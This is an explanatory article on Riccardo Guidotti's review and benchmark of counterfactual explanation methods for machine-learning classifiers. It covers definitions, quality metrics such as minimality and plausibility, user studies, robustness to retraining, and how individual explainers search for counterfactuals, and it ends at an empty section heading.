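# Riccardo Guidotti's Review and Benchmark of Counterfactual Explanations

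## What is a counterfactual explanation, and what does this review cover?

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different about a case for an automated decision to come out differently. Banks use machine learning to decide on loans, hospitals use it to predict disease, and universities use it to sort applicants. People who receive an unfavorable decision usually want to know what would change it. Computer scientists have written dozens of programs that search for these explanations. Guidotti (2022) reviewed the programs in *Counterfactual explanations and how to find them*, sorted them by how they search, and tested some of them on the same data. Riccardo Guidotti works at the University of Pisa, and the review appeared in the journal *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery*.

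### The refused loan and the two definitions

In Guidotti's example, a bank's AI system refuses a loan to a customer who earns $12,000 a year and has other debts with the bank. The system would grant the loan to an otherwise identical customer who earned $15,000 and had no other debts. The applicant learns from this comparison that these two changes together would have reversed the refusal.

Income and debts are features, the pieces of information the system receives about each person. A case, written x, gives a value for each feature. The system is a classifier, written b, which sorts cases into outcomes such as "grant" and "refuse". It is also a black box, meaning that a person cannot follow how it reaches its decisions. Neural networks are the usual example, and even a toy network that predicts law students' grades from three features has hundreds of numerical weights. The imagined second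 customer is the counterfactual, written x'.

Guidotti's first definition puts this formally. Given a classifier b that outputs the decision y = b(x) for a case x, a counterfactual explanation consists of a case x' such that

b(x') ≠ y, and the difference between x and x' is minimal.

The difference is the set of values in x' that do not match those in x:

δ(x, x') = { x'ᵢ : x'ᵢ ≠ xᵢ }.

In the loan example, this set has two members, an income of $15,000 and no other debts, and it is the part the applicant would want to read.

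Guidotti deliberately leaves "minimal" open. It can mean that as few features as possible change, or that the changes are small in total. These can conflict. For example, a large rise in income is one change, while paying off debts and buying a car are two changes that may be smaller in total. He uses "minimality" for the number of changed features and "similarity" for distance. If "minimal" means changing as few features as possible, the loan example qualifies only if neither change would have been enough alone. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, include that condition in their definition. They require an explanation to be irreducible, meaning that changing only some of its features leaves the decision the same.

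The second definition concerns the program that does the searching. A counterfactual explainer is a function

f_k(x, b, X) = C, where C = {x'₁, …, x'ₕ} and h ≤ k.

A counterfactual explainer takes the case x, the black box b and a reference set X of known cases, such as the bank's past customers. It returns a set C of at most k counterfactuals, where k is the number the user requested. Each must be valid, meaning that b's output for it differs from b's output for x. If the explainer finds none, C is empty. Most explainers in the literature look for a single counterfactual, so k is 1.

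The two definitions are not fully consistent. Only the closest counterfactual (or several that tie) can have a minimal difference from x, yet the second definition admits any valid one. The looser definition is useful because, as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, the closest counterfactual may require changing something the person cannot change, while one slightly further away requires changing something they can.

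Wachter and her co-authors did more than anyone to bring the idea into machine learning. They took it from philosophy, where David Lewis had analysed sentences of the form "if this had been so, that would have followed" by asking what happens in the closest possible world where the first part is true. In their version, the closest world is the one reached by the smallest change to a person's data. Verma, Dickerson and Hines credit them with the first proposal in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (2020). Fernández-Loría and colleagues instead credit a paper on document classification that David Martens and Foster Provost published a few years earlier. Provost also co-wrote the later paper, but the claim is reasonable because he and Martens had already looked for words whose removal would change a document's label. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that work as the nearest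 to theirs but thought it too closely tied to text.

A counterfactual describes the classifier rather than the world. For example, an income of $15,000 would have secured the loan because of how the bank's system treats applications, which may have little to do with who repays. Verma and colleagues also note that the advice holds only if the bank still uses the same classifier when the applicant comes back.

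### How counterfactuals differ from other explanations

Researchers call counterfactual explanations post hoc because the explainer works on an already trained black box as it stands. The alternative is to build a model that people can read from the start, such as a short decision tree. Researchers also call these explanations local because each one concerns a single case, not the whole logic of the model. Guidotti qualifies both labels, noting that a counterfactual can be useful for a transparent model too, and that a large enough collection of them might explain the model as a whole.

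Feature-importance scores are the most familiar kind of local explanation. Programs such as LIME and SHAP give each feature a weight based on how much it raised or lowered the model's output. Fernández-Loría and colleagues argue that these weights do not show an applicant what would change the decision. Suppose a credit system rejects someone, and annual income and loan amount have the largest weights. The applicant still cannot tell whether changing one of them would be enough, whether both would have to change, or whether even changing both would not be enough.

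A typical system decides by computing a score, such as the probability that a loan applicant will default, and comparing it with a threshold. A feature can change the score a lot without moving it across the threshold, in which case it has a large weight but no effect on the decision. A valid counterfactual always crosses the threshold, because it is defined as a change to the input that changes the decision.

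But a single counterfactual shows only one way to reach a different outcome. This matters in discrimination cases. Wachter and colleagues argue that if the closest counterfactual changes the applicant's race, then the decision depended on race, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race played no part. Guidotti left LIME and SHAP out of his benchmark because he considers the feature-importance scores they produce a different kind of explanation from counterfactuals.

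Counterfactuals belong instead to the example-based explanations, which explain a case by comparing it with another. The best-known other type is the prototype, a typical case with the same outcome as x. A refused applicant, for example, would see a typical refused applicant. This may help the person recognise what kind of case the system treats theirs as, but it cannot show what separates a refusal from an approval, because both applicants were refused. Some authors also distinguish contrastive explanations, which compare two cases with different outcomes to show why the outcomes differ. Guidotti sees no practical difference between these and counterfactuals.

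Adversarial examples are much harder to keep apart. These are inputs that someone has altered slightly in order to fool a classifier, such as an image of a turtle that the machine labels a rifle. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, shows that one and the same optimization problem yields both. In each case the task is to find the x' that minimizes

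d(x, x') + λ · d'(b(x'), y_des).

The first term is the distance between the original and the altered case. The second is the distance between the classifier's output and the desired output, and λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

Freiesleben uses a loan application to distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. An applicant who learns that she needed €5,000 more in salary and one fewer outstanding loan has a counterfactual explanation. If she gets the loan by adding two imaginary pets to the form, that is an adversarial example, because nothing about her has changed and the system has made a mistake. On his account, an adversarial example must be misclassified relative to the true answer, but a counterfactual need not be. A counterfactual must be as close to the original as possible, a requirement that can be looser for adversarial examples.

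Guidotti distinguishes counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples by their purpose. An attacker wants to deceive the classifier, ideally, with images, through a change people wouldn't notice, while an explainer wants to find a change that means something to people. That is a fair description of the two fields, but his formal definition of a counterfactual includes neither the purpose nor the true answer, so the smallest change that fools the classifier satisfies it. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which popular methods of the two kinds are equivalent, and derive upper limits on how far apart their solutions can be. To do more than fool the classifier, a counterfactual needs qualities that the definition doesn't require, such as resemblance to cases that really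 occur.

### The paper, its dates and its funding

Guidotti, the review's only author, submitted it on 1 April 2021. The journal accepted it on 18 March 2022 and published it online that year. The printed version came out in 2024, in volume 38, number 5. Atzmueller, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2024) write in that issue's opening editorial, *Explainable and interpretable machine learning and data mining*, that they first called for papers in the fall of 2020, received 81 and accepted 24. Some writers therefore cite the same text as Guidotti (2022) and others as Guidotti (2024), while the editors list it under 2023.

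The acknowledgements list four European Union grants: SoBigData++, HumanE AI Net, TAILOR and XAI. XAI, number 834756, is an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council (ERC) to the computer scientist Fosca Giannotti. KDD Lab, the research group's own laboratory, announced in *ERC Advanced Grant to Fosca Giannotti* that the grant was worth €2.5 million over five years.

The project aimed to work out how to construct meaningful explanations of opaque AI systems. Giannotti's summary in *Justifying AI decision making*, an entry in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, opens with a wealthy friend whose bank offered him a credit card with a very low limit. The teller could not say why, and the friend took the matter up to the bank's executives. An algorithm had marked him down because the previous owner of his house had bad credit.

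In *Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making*, CORDIS's report for the last period, ending 30 September 2025, the team counts about 150 publications and groups its main results into four types of explanation. Two involve counterfactuals. One type consists of pairs of rules, the first giving the reason for a decision and the second giving what would reverse it. The team puts LORE, the method behind these rules, at the core of the whole project. The other type consists of contrasting examples for images and time series. Guidotti was the lead author of the LORE paper, so he had experience building explainers before he compared them in the review.

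### How Guidotti chose the papers, and what he added to earlier surveys

Guidotti judged a systematic keyword search practically impossible because writers on counterfactuals use so many different terms. He started with a core set of highly cited conference papers and followed citations to and from them, up to two steps away. He also searched Google and Google Scholar with keywords from the core papers. He kept work published in journals or conferences, unpublished papers with a fair number of citations, and methods that came with a well-documented software library. Most of what he kept concerns classifiers because most of the literature does.

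This is a sensible way to search a young field with no settled vocabulary, but it favours papers that other researchers had already noticed, and starting from different core papers could have produced a different collection. Atzmueller and colleagues call the result "exhaustive", a claim the procedure can't support.

Others had surveyed counterfactual explanations before Guidotti. André Artelt and Barbara Hammer described efficient ways to compute counterfactuals for particular types of model, but did not classify the methods. Ilia Stepin and co-authors documented their literature search very carefully, but concentrated on competing definitions. Amir-Hossein Karimi and co-authors classified methods much as Guidotti does, in a survey about recourse, which means what people can do about an unfavourable decision. Christoph Molnar explained two methods in detail in his textbook and did not claim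 to cover the rest.

The closest predecessor is the review by Verma and colleagues, who rated 39 papers against a fixed list of desirable properties. Guidotti complains that they stay at a very high level and give no hint of how the methods find their counterfactuals. That is a little harsh, since they build up the general optimization formula term by term. But they do not explain the methods one at a time, so Guidotti set out to describe how each one works and to classify them by search strategy.

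His other addition is the benchmark. He observes that people who propose a new explainer tend to compare it with the original method of Wachter and colleagues and with variants of their own method. Two broader comparisons existed by 2021. Raphael Mazzine and David Martens had tested a different group of explainers, mainly on how close their counterfactuals are to the original case. Martin Pawelczyk and co-authors had released CARLA, a software library for such tests, and Guidotti says that his benchmark includes every explainer they tried. He also published his code. Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations*, credit him for this but find the code hard to adapt to new experiments. They are not entirely independent of Guidotti's work, since Giannotti is one of them and the same ERC grant helped to fund their survey.

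Researchers have no agreed way to evaluate explanations, so Guidotti asks readers to treat the benchmark as a "showcase" and not as "absolute truth". He wants to help them choose explainers that suit their own problem, and says he does not mean to name the best. Near the end, though, he tentatively advises readers to start with explainers that draw their values from real cases.

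## What makes a counterfactual good, and how is that measured?

An applicant who earns $12,000 might learn that the bank would lend to her if she earned $10 million. This counterfactual is valid but useless to her, so researchers also ask for other qualities. Guidotti lists eight qualities that a counterfactual should have and three that an explainer should have, and gives formulas for most of them. Each formula scores the set C of counterfactuals that an explainer returns for one case, and he averages the scores over all the cases.

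### Validity

Guidotti has no separate score for validity, because an altered case that leaves the decision unchanged does not count under his definition. He measures how many of the k requested counterfactuals the explainer found:

size = |C| / k.

*CEL* (2026), a software library and benchmark, instead counts how often an explainer's counterfactuals reach a chosen target outcome. The target matters when there are more than two outcomes. If a system sorts people into low, medium and high risk, a counterfactual that moves someone from medium to high risk is valid by Guidotti's formula, but it is probably not what the person wanted to know. His formula also treats a counterfactual that barely crosses the classifier's threshold the same as one that clears it easily, and that difference matters once the bank updates its system.

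### Minimality and similarity

A counterfactual is minimal if no other valid counterfactual changes fewer features. The score is the average share of features changed:

dis_count = (1 / (|C| · m)) Σ Σ diff(x'ᵢ, xᵢ).

Here m is the number of features, and diff is 1 if two values differ and 0 if they are the same. The sums run over the counterfactuals in C and over the features.

Similarity requires the distance d(x, x') to stay below some limit chosen in advance. Its score, dis_dist, is the average distance from x to the counterfactuals in C. The distance has to combine numbers, such as income, with categories, such as type of housing:

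d(a, b) = (1/m_con) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ| / MADᵢ + (1/m_cat) Σ diff(aᵢ, bᵢ).

The first sum covers the m_con numerical features, and the second covers the m_cat categorical ones. MADᵢ is the median absolute deviation, which measures how spread out a feature is. It is the median distance of the feature's known values from their own median. Dividing by it puts features with different units, such as dollars and months, on a common scale.

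Suppose an applicant earns 12,000 and wants a loan for 24 months. The deviation is 3,000 for income and 6 months for duration, and the bank also records two categorical features. Two counterfactuals would both secure the loan:

| | Income | Duration | Distance from x | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant x | 12,000 | 24 months | | |
| Counterfactual A | 15,000 | 24 months | 0.5 | 1 of 4 |
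| Counterfactual B | 12,300 | 23 months | 0.13 | 2 of 4 |

For A, the income term is 3,000/3,000 = 1, which is halved to 0.5 because there are two numerical features. For B, the terms are 300/3,000 = 0.1 and 1/6 ≈ 0.17, and half their sum is about 0.13. B is therefore more similar, while A is more minimal because it changes only one feature.

Neither score shows which counterfactual the applicant should prefer. She could shorten the loan by a month today, while a raise of 3,000 might take years. Guidotti suggests that features could be weighted by how hard they are to change, but his formulas contain no such weights. The distance still weights features implicitly, because the effect of switching a categorical feature depends on how many there are. Switching one of two adds 0.5, as much as the whole raise in A, while switching one of ten would add only 0.1.

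The minimality score counts a raise of one dollar the same as a raise of a million. It also doesn't show whether fewer changes would have been enough, even though the definition of minimality depends on that. Checking this can be very hard. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) prove that even for classifiers that can be written as a logical formula over yes/no features, it is co-NP-complete to confirm that a counterfactual changes the fewest features or is the closest. This means no known method is fast in every case.

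### Plausibility

A plausible counterfactual resembles cases that occur in the reference set X. Guidotti's definition has two parts: no value should lie outside the range found in X, and the counterfactual as a whole should not be an outlier. His score, which should be low, is the average distance from each counterfactual to the nearest known case:

impl = (1/|C|) Σ min d(x', z), with the minimum taken over all z in X.

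Guidotti admits that an impossible combination of values can get a good score. One of his datasets, on people's incomes, has eight categorical features, including marital status and relationship. Changing the marital status of a real man whose relationship is recorded as "husband" to "never married" creates an impossible record, but it lies only 1/8 = 0.125 from a known case.

Another weakness of the formula is that the nearest known case can have either outcome. A counterfactual that barely differs from a typical refused applicant is also close to other refused applicants, so it scores well without resembling anyone who got a loan.

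As alternatives, Guidotti mentions programs that detect outliers and a stricter test that looks for a chain of small steps linking the counterfactual to a real case. *CEL* instead uses a density model, which estimates how common each combination of values is. A good density model should give the never-married husband a very low score, but the result depends on how well the model has learned the data.

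### Actionability

A counterfactual is actionable if it changes only features on a list A of changeable ones. The score is

act = (number of counterfactuals in C that change only features in A) / k.

Because the formula divides by k, an explainer that returns two actionable counterfactuals when the user asked for three scores 0.67.

Guidotti calls this a "soft" definition because it checks one feature at a time. A person may be able to move to a certain town or take a certain job, but not both, because the town has no such jobs. He knew of no method in his review that handled such combinations. A plain list of features also doesn't specify the direction in which each can change. An applicant can gain a degree but not lose one, so Jiang, Leofante and colleagues define actionability in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* as changing features only in realistic directions.

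Someone also has to decide which features to list as unchangeable. Guidotti relied on common sense and the feature names. For the income data, he marked education as unchangeable, which is debatable because adults can take evening classes.

### Diversity, stability, discriminative power and causality

Diversity matters when an explainer returns several counterfactuals. Three that propose incomes of 14,800, 15,000 and 15,100 help less than three that propose a higher income, owning a car and paying off other debts. Guidotti scores diversity by distance and by the share of features that differ:

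div_dist = (1/|C|²) Σ Σ d(x', x''),

div_count = (1 / (|C|² · m)) Σ Σ Σ diff(x'ᵢ, x''ᵢ).

The sums run over all ordered pairs of counterfactuals, including each one paired with itself. A and B are 0.53 apart, but their div_dist is 0.27 because two of the four pairs match a counterfactual with itself and so have a distance of zero.

Stability belongs to the explainer. Two similar applicants whom the bank refuses should get similar advice. Let z be the known case closest to x that has the same decision, and C_z the counterfactuals the explainer returns for z. Then

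inst = (1 / (1 + d(x, z))) · (1 / (|C| · |C_z|)) Σ Σ d(x', z'),

where x' runs over C and z' over C_z. A low score is good. Setting z = x and running the explainer twice shows whether it repeats itself, although a diverse set scores above zero even against an exact copy.

A counterfactual x' has discriminative power if a person who compares it with x can see why the two get different decisions. Guidotti concedes that this is subjective and hard to measure without experiments on people, so he uses a simple nearest-neighbour classifier instead. It gives each case the label of the most similar example it has, and its only examples are x and the counterfactuals in C. The classifier labels the k known cases closest to x that have the same decision as x and the k closest that have a different one. Discriminative power is the share it labels correctly. Guidotti chose this classifier because it is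 simple and because people also reason from examples.

In the loan example, if the simple classifier has only x and A as examples, it predicts a loan for anyone who earns more than 13,500, the midpoint between the two incomes. If it has only x and B, it predicts a refusal for anyone who wants a 24-month loan, even someone who earns 20,000, because they are closer to x than to B whatever their income. B is the closer counterfactual, but it is a poor example to learn from. The test doesn't show whether a person would draw the same conclusion.

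Causality means that a counterfactual respects known causal links between features. If a longer loan carries a higher interest rate, a counterfactual that changes the duration should change the rate as well. Guidotti represents these links as a graph with arrows from causes to effects, but gives no score for causality because he knew of no paper that had defined one. Fairness requires a counterfactual to stay valid if the person belonged to a different demographic group, and he gives no score for it either. The remaining quality, efficiency, is measured by running time.

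### Can one counterfactual have all of these qualities?

Amgoud and Cooper approach the question by proof. They write down nine properties of explainers, called axioms, and show that seven combinations of them are impossible. One of the seven consists of these three demands:

- The explainer returns at least one counterfactual for every case.
- The counterfactual names only values that the case does not already have.
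- Those values guarantee a different decision, whatever the other features are.

In a small example from their appendix, a classifier has two yes/no features and gives the same decision to (no, yes) and (yes, no). For the case (no, yes), the only new values available are "yes" for the first feature and "no" for the second. But a case with both values is (yes, no), which gets the same decision, so no choice of new values can guarantee a change.

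Nearly all existing explainers avoid the problem by producing counterfactuals that are only meant to change the decision for this applicant, with everything else about her unchanged. An income of 15,000 would get her the loan, but the bank may still refuse someone else who earns 15,000.

These theorems do not show that Guidotti's qualities conflict. Amgoud and Cooper treat minimality, plausibility, diversity and the others as ways of choosing among the counterfactuals that an explainer could return. The one clash they point out is that insisting on actionability can leave an explainer with nothing to return. If an applicant could get the loan only by being younger, no actionable counterfactual exists. Whether other qualities conflict depends on the case. If A and B were the only counterfactuals available, the applicant could have the fewest changes or the smallest distance, but not both.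 In another case, a single counterfactual might have both.

Even when a good counterfactual exists, it still has to be found. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven large language models to explain their own decisions. Each model classified a case, for example whether a person of a given age and education earns more than $50,000, and then altered the case to try to change its decision. The researchers checked the altered case in a new conversation. Their three datasets were small enough to contain every possible combination of values, so they could find the closest valid counterfactual for each case and compare it with the model's.

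On the income data, 97.14% of the counterfactuals were valid on average when the researchers simply asked for one. Validity fell to 36.30% when they asked for the smallest possible change, meaning the closest counterfactual, which is Guidotti's similarity. Without that instruction, the models changed more than necessary. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet and four floors, 46% of the time. With the instruction, the models usually changed too little to cross the threshold. Across all three datasets, they found the closest valid counterfactual in 2.89% of cases without the instruction and 14.9% with it.

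A closest valid counterfactual existed in the data, so the drop does not reflect a logical conflict. The models had to predict their own behaviour, whereas an ordinary explainer can run the classifier on each candidate and discard the failures. An erratic classifier does not explain the drop either, because 91.4% of one model's invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the income question. The exact percentages are dated, because much stronger models have replaced the seven tested, though the more capable of those seven did not clearly do better.

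### Do close or plausible counterfactuals help people more?

Most of these qualities rest on researchers' intuitions about what people want. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) cites a review which found that only about one in three studies of counterfactual explanations involved users. It also reports an experiment comparing close counterfactuals with plausible ones.

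Their participants played zookeepers who had to feed a pack of aliens. In each of twelve rounds they chose how many leaves of five plants to serve, and the pack grew or shrank according to a hidden rule that involved three of the plants. After every second round the game showed them what they could have served to get a better result. One group saw the better meal closest to the one they had served, while the other saw only meals from the model's training data, as in methods that draw counterfactuals from a reference set.

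Among the 74 participants who passed the quality checks, those who saw the closest meals had larger packs in the last two rounds than those who saw the plausible meals. Kuhl and colleagues had expected the plausible meals to teach people more. Both groups rated the explanations about equally helpful. The researchers suggest that plausible meals were harder to learn from because they differed more from what people had just served.

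This is evidence against assuming that plausible counterfactuals are better for people, but it doesn't show whether they are better for loan applicants. Most applicants have some idea of what a realistic salary is, while nobody knows what a plausible diet for an alien looks like. The difference between the groups over the whole game was also not statistically significant. The group shown the closest counterfactuals did well at feeding but no better than chance at naming the plants that mattered, and the group shown plausible ones named them somewhat better than chance.

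Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, compared seven automatic scores with human ratings. The scores included the number of features changed, the distance from the original case and the distance to known cases. For the ratings, 167 people judged 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease on questions such as whether the explanation was understandable, plausible and satisfying. The correlations were generally weak and varied between datasets. Combining more scores did not reliably improve predictions of the ratings, and often made the predictions worse.

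With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations, so it may have missed moderate ones. All the counterfactuals also came from one explainer, CEGP, and their average ratings were close together, which left little variation for any score to predict. Still, a score that could replace human judgement should have correlated strongly with the ratings, and none of the seven did so consistently.

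Part of the trouble may be that people care about qualities the formulas don't measure. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) uses ratings from 206 people, who judged counterfactuals on overall satisfaction and on qualities including trust, completeness and fairness. Guidotti gives no formula for trust or completeness. A counterfactual can change one feature slightly and still omit what the applicant most wanted to know.

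### Does a counterfactual survive retraining?

A bank may retrain its classifier before an applicant comes back. Guidotti leaves this problem to future research, and none of his scores covers it. His stability score compares the advice for similar people under one fixed classifier.

The missing quality is what Jiang and colleagues call robustness to model changes. A robust counterfactual x' keeps its outcome when the classifier M changes slightly to M', so M(x') = M'(x'). Researchers usually measure this by retraining the classifier, for example on different data, and counting how many counterfactuals are still valid. A stricter test, Δ-robustness, requires a counterfactual to stay valid under every classifier whose parameters differ from the original's by no more than a set amount.

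In *RobustX*, Jiang, Marzari and colleagues (2025) applied the stricter test to 102 cases from a radar-signal dataset, using a small neural network. All six explainers they compared produced only valid counterfactuals. The explainer that looks for the closest counterfactual had an average distance of 2.95, and none of its counterfactuals passed the test. Three explainers designed for robustness passed every time, at average distances between 6.02 and 7.30.

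The closest counterfactual is fragile because it lies right at the classifier's threshold, where a tiny shift can undo it. Distance alone does not protect a counterfactual. In a demonstration on one dataset, a counterfactual failed the test if even one of the permitted classifiers would reverse it. An explainer that picks the nearest real case had an average distance of 5.76, but only 51.6% of its counterfactuals passed, while another reached 64.8% at a distance of 4.84. Because the test is so strict, a score of zero does not mean that every counterfactual would fail after an ordinary update. But the loan applicant in the example has reason to worry about B, because its extra 300 in income and one month less may be the easiest change to make, but also the easiest for the bank to undo if it only just crosses the threshold.

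## How do the methods find counterfactuals?

Even a short loan application has too many altered versions for anyone to check them all, so every explainer needs a way to search. Guidotti sorts the explainers by this search strategy. His main table has 60 entries:

| Strategy | How it searches | Entries | Explainers he tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization | Combines the desired qualities in one formula and minimizes it | 30 | WACH, CEM, CEGP, CEML, DiCE |
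| Heuristic search | Creates or improves candidates by a rule of thumb | 20 | GSG |
| Decision trees | Imitates the black box with a readable tree | 5 | TBCE |
| Instance-based | Looks for similar known cases with a different outcome | 4 | NNCE, CBCE |
| Brute force | Tries every combination on a grid | 1 | BF |

Guidotti also tested RCE, a random search that has no row of its own in the table. The groups overlap, and he concedes that the instance-based and tree methods could count as heuristic searches. About half of the 60 methods can handle actionability, but only six account for causal links between features.

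### Real values and generated values

The methods also differ in where they get the values in a counterfactual. An endogenous explainer returns a known case, or builds a counterfactual only from feature values that occur in the reference set. An exogenous explainer generates values, for example by drawing random numbers, and may produce an income that no known customer has. Most of the methods are exogenous.

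Guidotti holds that only endogenous explainers guarantee plausibility. Some optimization methods penalize implausible counterfactuals, but other terms in the objective can outweigh the penalty.

He is right about penalties, but he overstates what endogenous methods guarantee. A counterfactual that mixes the values of two customers may describe an impossible person, unlike one that copies a real past customer. An explainer that produced the never-married husband would still be endogenous, because both values occur in the income data. For such mixtures, endogenous methods guarantee only the first part of his definition of plausibility, that no value lies outside the known range.

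### Optimization

WACH is the method of Wachter and her co-authors. It looks for the x' that minimizes

λ(b(x') − y')² + d(x, x').

This formula is a version of the one that also produces adversarial examples, with the terms in the other order. Here b(x') is the classifier's score for the altered case, such as the probability of approval, and y' is the desired score.

WACH starts with a random x' and a value for λ, then adjusts x' to make the total as small as possible. As long as the score differs from y' by more than a chosen tolerance, it raises λ and repeats the search.

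Suppose that only income can change. The applicant earns 12,000 and has a score of 0.2, each extra 1,000 of income adds 0.1 to the score, and the bank lends to applicants who score at least 0.5. The target is 0.6, the tolerance is 0.1, and the median absolute deviation of income is 3,000, as before.

| λ | Best income | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12,000 | 0.20 | No change, so WACH raises λ |
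| 10 | 14,333 | 0.43 | Still refused, so WACH raises λ |
| 20 | 15,167 | 0.52 | Loan granted, so WACH stops |

An income of 15,000 would have been enough, but WACH overshoots slightly because its result depends on the target, the tolerance and the steps by which λ increases. Guidotti objects that nobody knows in advance how to set the tolerance or the initial λ.

Minimizing is easiest when the black box is differentiable, meaning a program can calculate how the score responds to a tiny change in each feature. Neural networks usually are. If the program has access only to the outputs, it can estimate each response by running the classifier twice per feature. For a small image of 28 by 28 pixels, this takes 1,568 runs for every step of the search, according to *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019).

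Nothing in WACH's formula favours plausible cases. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, address this with CEM, the contrastive explanations method. CEM looks for something absent from a case whose presence would change the decision. Given a handwritten 3, for example, it finds a short horizontal line at the top that would make the classifier read a 5. It writes the counterfactual as x + δ, where δ is the change, and minimizes

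α·f + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂².

The term f is low when another outcome scores higher than the original one. The next two terms are the sum of the sizes of the changes and the sum of their squares, which keep the changes few and small. The numbers α, β and γ are weights.

AE is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a case and then rebuilds it. Because it was trained on known cases, it should rebuild similar cases well and unusual ones badly, so the last term penalizes unusual cases. This term is optional, and Dhurandhar and colleagues left it out for a set of brain scans that was too small to train an autoencoder.

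Guidotti prints this last term as γ‖δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂², without the first x. This compares the change alone with the whole rebuilt case, so even a perfectly rebuilt counterfactual would get a penalty of γ‖x‖₂². It looks like a misprint, since he correctly describes the term in the text as the error in rebuilding x'. It should not have affected his benchmark, which used an existing software library.

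One weakness of the autoencoder is that it rewards resemblance to any known cases, including those with the original outcome. Van Looveren and Klaise show a handwritten 5 that CEM's formula turned into a supposed 3, although the image still looked like a 5. They also describe a house valued below £500,000. Adding bedrooms on paper might raise the valuation above that, but the house would still have the floor area of a cheaper one.

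Their method, CEGP, adds a prototype to the formula. In this case the prototype is a typical case with a different outcome from x. CEGP finds it in four steps:

1. The black box labels a sample of known cases.
2. An encoder, the compressing half of an autoencoder, turns each case into a short list of numbers.
3. For each other outcome, CEGP averages the lists of the K cases nearest to x. This average is the prototype.
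4. CEGP picks the nearest prototype and adds a penalty for the distance between it and the encoded counterfactual.

If no encoder is available, a real case near x with a different outcome can serve as the prototype. The prototype also guides the search, so CEGP can drop the term f and run the classifier only once per step, to check the decision. However, the resulting counterfactuals often change more features.

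DiCE, short for Diverse Counterfactual Explanations, searches for k counterfactuals at once. It minimizes

(1/k) Σ max(0, 1 − y'·logit(b(x'ᵢ))) + (λ₁/k) Σ d(x'ᵢ, x) − λ₂·div(x'₁, …, x'ₖ).

With y' = 1 for approval, the first term of DiCE's loss falls to zero once the probability of approval reaches about 0.73, so raising the probability further does not reduce the loss. The second term keeps the counterfactuals close to x, and the third rewards diversity among them. Users can also specify which features may change.

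CEML, the remaining optimization method in the benchmark, is a software toolbox that uses different procedures for different types of classifier.

Optimization methods can easily account for another quality by adding a term to the objective. But someone has to choose the weights, the search can be slow, and a low total does not mean that every quality is good. Some of the other optimization methods offer firmer guarantees. MACE, for example, translates the classifier into logical formulas and uses a solver to check whether any counterfactual exists within a given distance. It can find the nearest one by reducing that distance. Grouping MACE with WACH hides a large difference, because WACH may return a counterfactual that is not the closest.

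### Heuristic, random and brute-force search

Heuristic methods give up such guarantees for speed. Growing spheres generation (GSG) needs only the black box's outputs. It creates random cases within a sphere around x. If any of them gets a different decision from x, it halves the radius and tries again, until every case in the sphere gets the same decision as x. It then returns the valid case closest to x from the previous, larger sphere.

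This works without knowing where the classifier's threshold lies. However, the random cases can miss a closer counterfactual, and nothing ensures that the one they find is plausible. They also tend to differ from x in every numerical feature, which is bad for minimality.

Several other heuristic methods use genetic algorithms, which keep the best candidates, combine them and change them at random over many rounds. One of these, MOC, returns a set of counterfactuals with different trade-offs between the qualities, so nobody has to choose weights for them beforehand.

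BF, the brute-force explainer, divides each feature's range into bins and tries a representative value from each bin, first for single features and then for combinations. Suppose there are 20 features with 10 values each:

- Changing one feature gives 20 × 10 = 200 candidates.
- Changing two gives 190 pairs × 100 combinations of values = 19,000.
- Changing three gives 1,140 triples × 1,000 combinations = 1,140,000.

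Guidotti's formula for this count multiplies by the number of values only once, however many features change together. For three features it gives 1,140 × 20 × 10 = 228,000, about a fifth of the true count, and the gap widens with each additional feature.

If BF tries every combination up to some number of features, it finds the fewest changes that work on its grid, but it can miss a counterfactual whose values lie between grid points. In practice users limit it to a few simultaneous changes, so it fails when a case needs more.

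RCE chooses features and values at random and returns the result if it is valid. This is simple and takes little computation, but it may change ten features when two would have been enough.

### Searching among known cases

NNCE, the nearest-neighbour explainer, selects counterfactuals from known cases instead of searching for new values. It sorts the cases with a different decision from x by distance and returns the k closest. An applicant refused a loan would see the most similar customers who got one. These examples are plausible because they are real people, but they may differ from the applicant in many features at once. The k closest may also be very similar to one another.

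NNCE also does not ensure actionability by itself, since the most similar successful customer might be ten years younger than the applicant. A simple fix is to replace the unchangeable features with the applicant's own values. The result is no longer a real customer, so the explainer has to check again that the black box would approve it.

CBCE, the case-based explainer, collects pairs of very similar known cases that received different decisions. It then copies only the values that differ within a pair, rather than a whole known case. Suppose a refused customer earned 11,000 and had another debt, while an otherwise identical approved customer earned 15,000 and had no other debt. For a new applicant who resembles the refused customer, CBCE copies the income of 15,000 and the lack of other debt, and keeps the rest of her values. If the black box still refuses her, CBCE can try another pair.

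CBCE can suggest fewer changes than NNCE because the two cases in a pair differ little. But it depends on finding a suitable pair, and the resulting endogenous counterfactual mixes her values with someone else's, so it may not describe a real person.

### Decision trees and LORE

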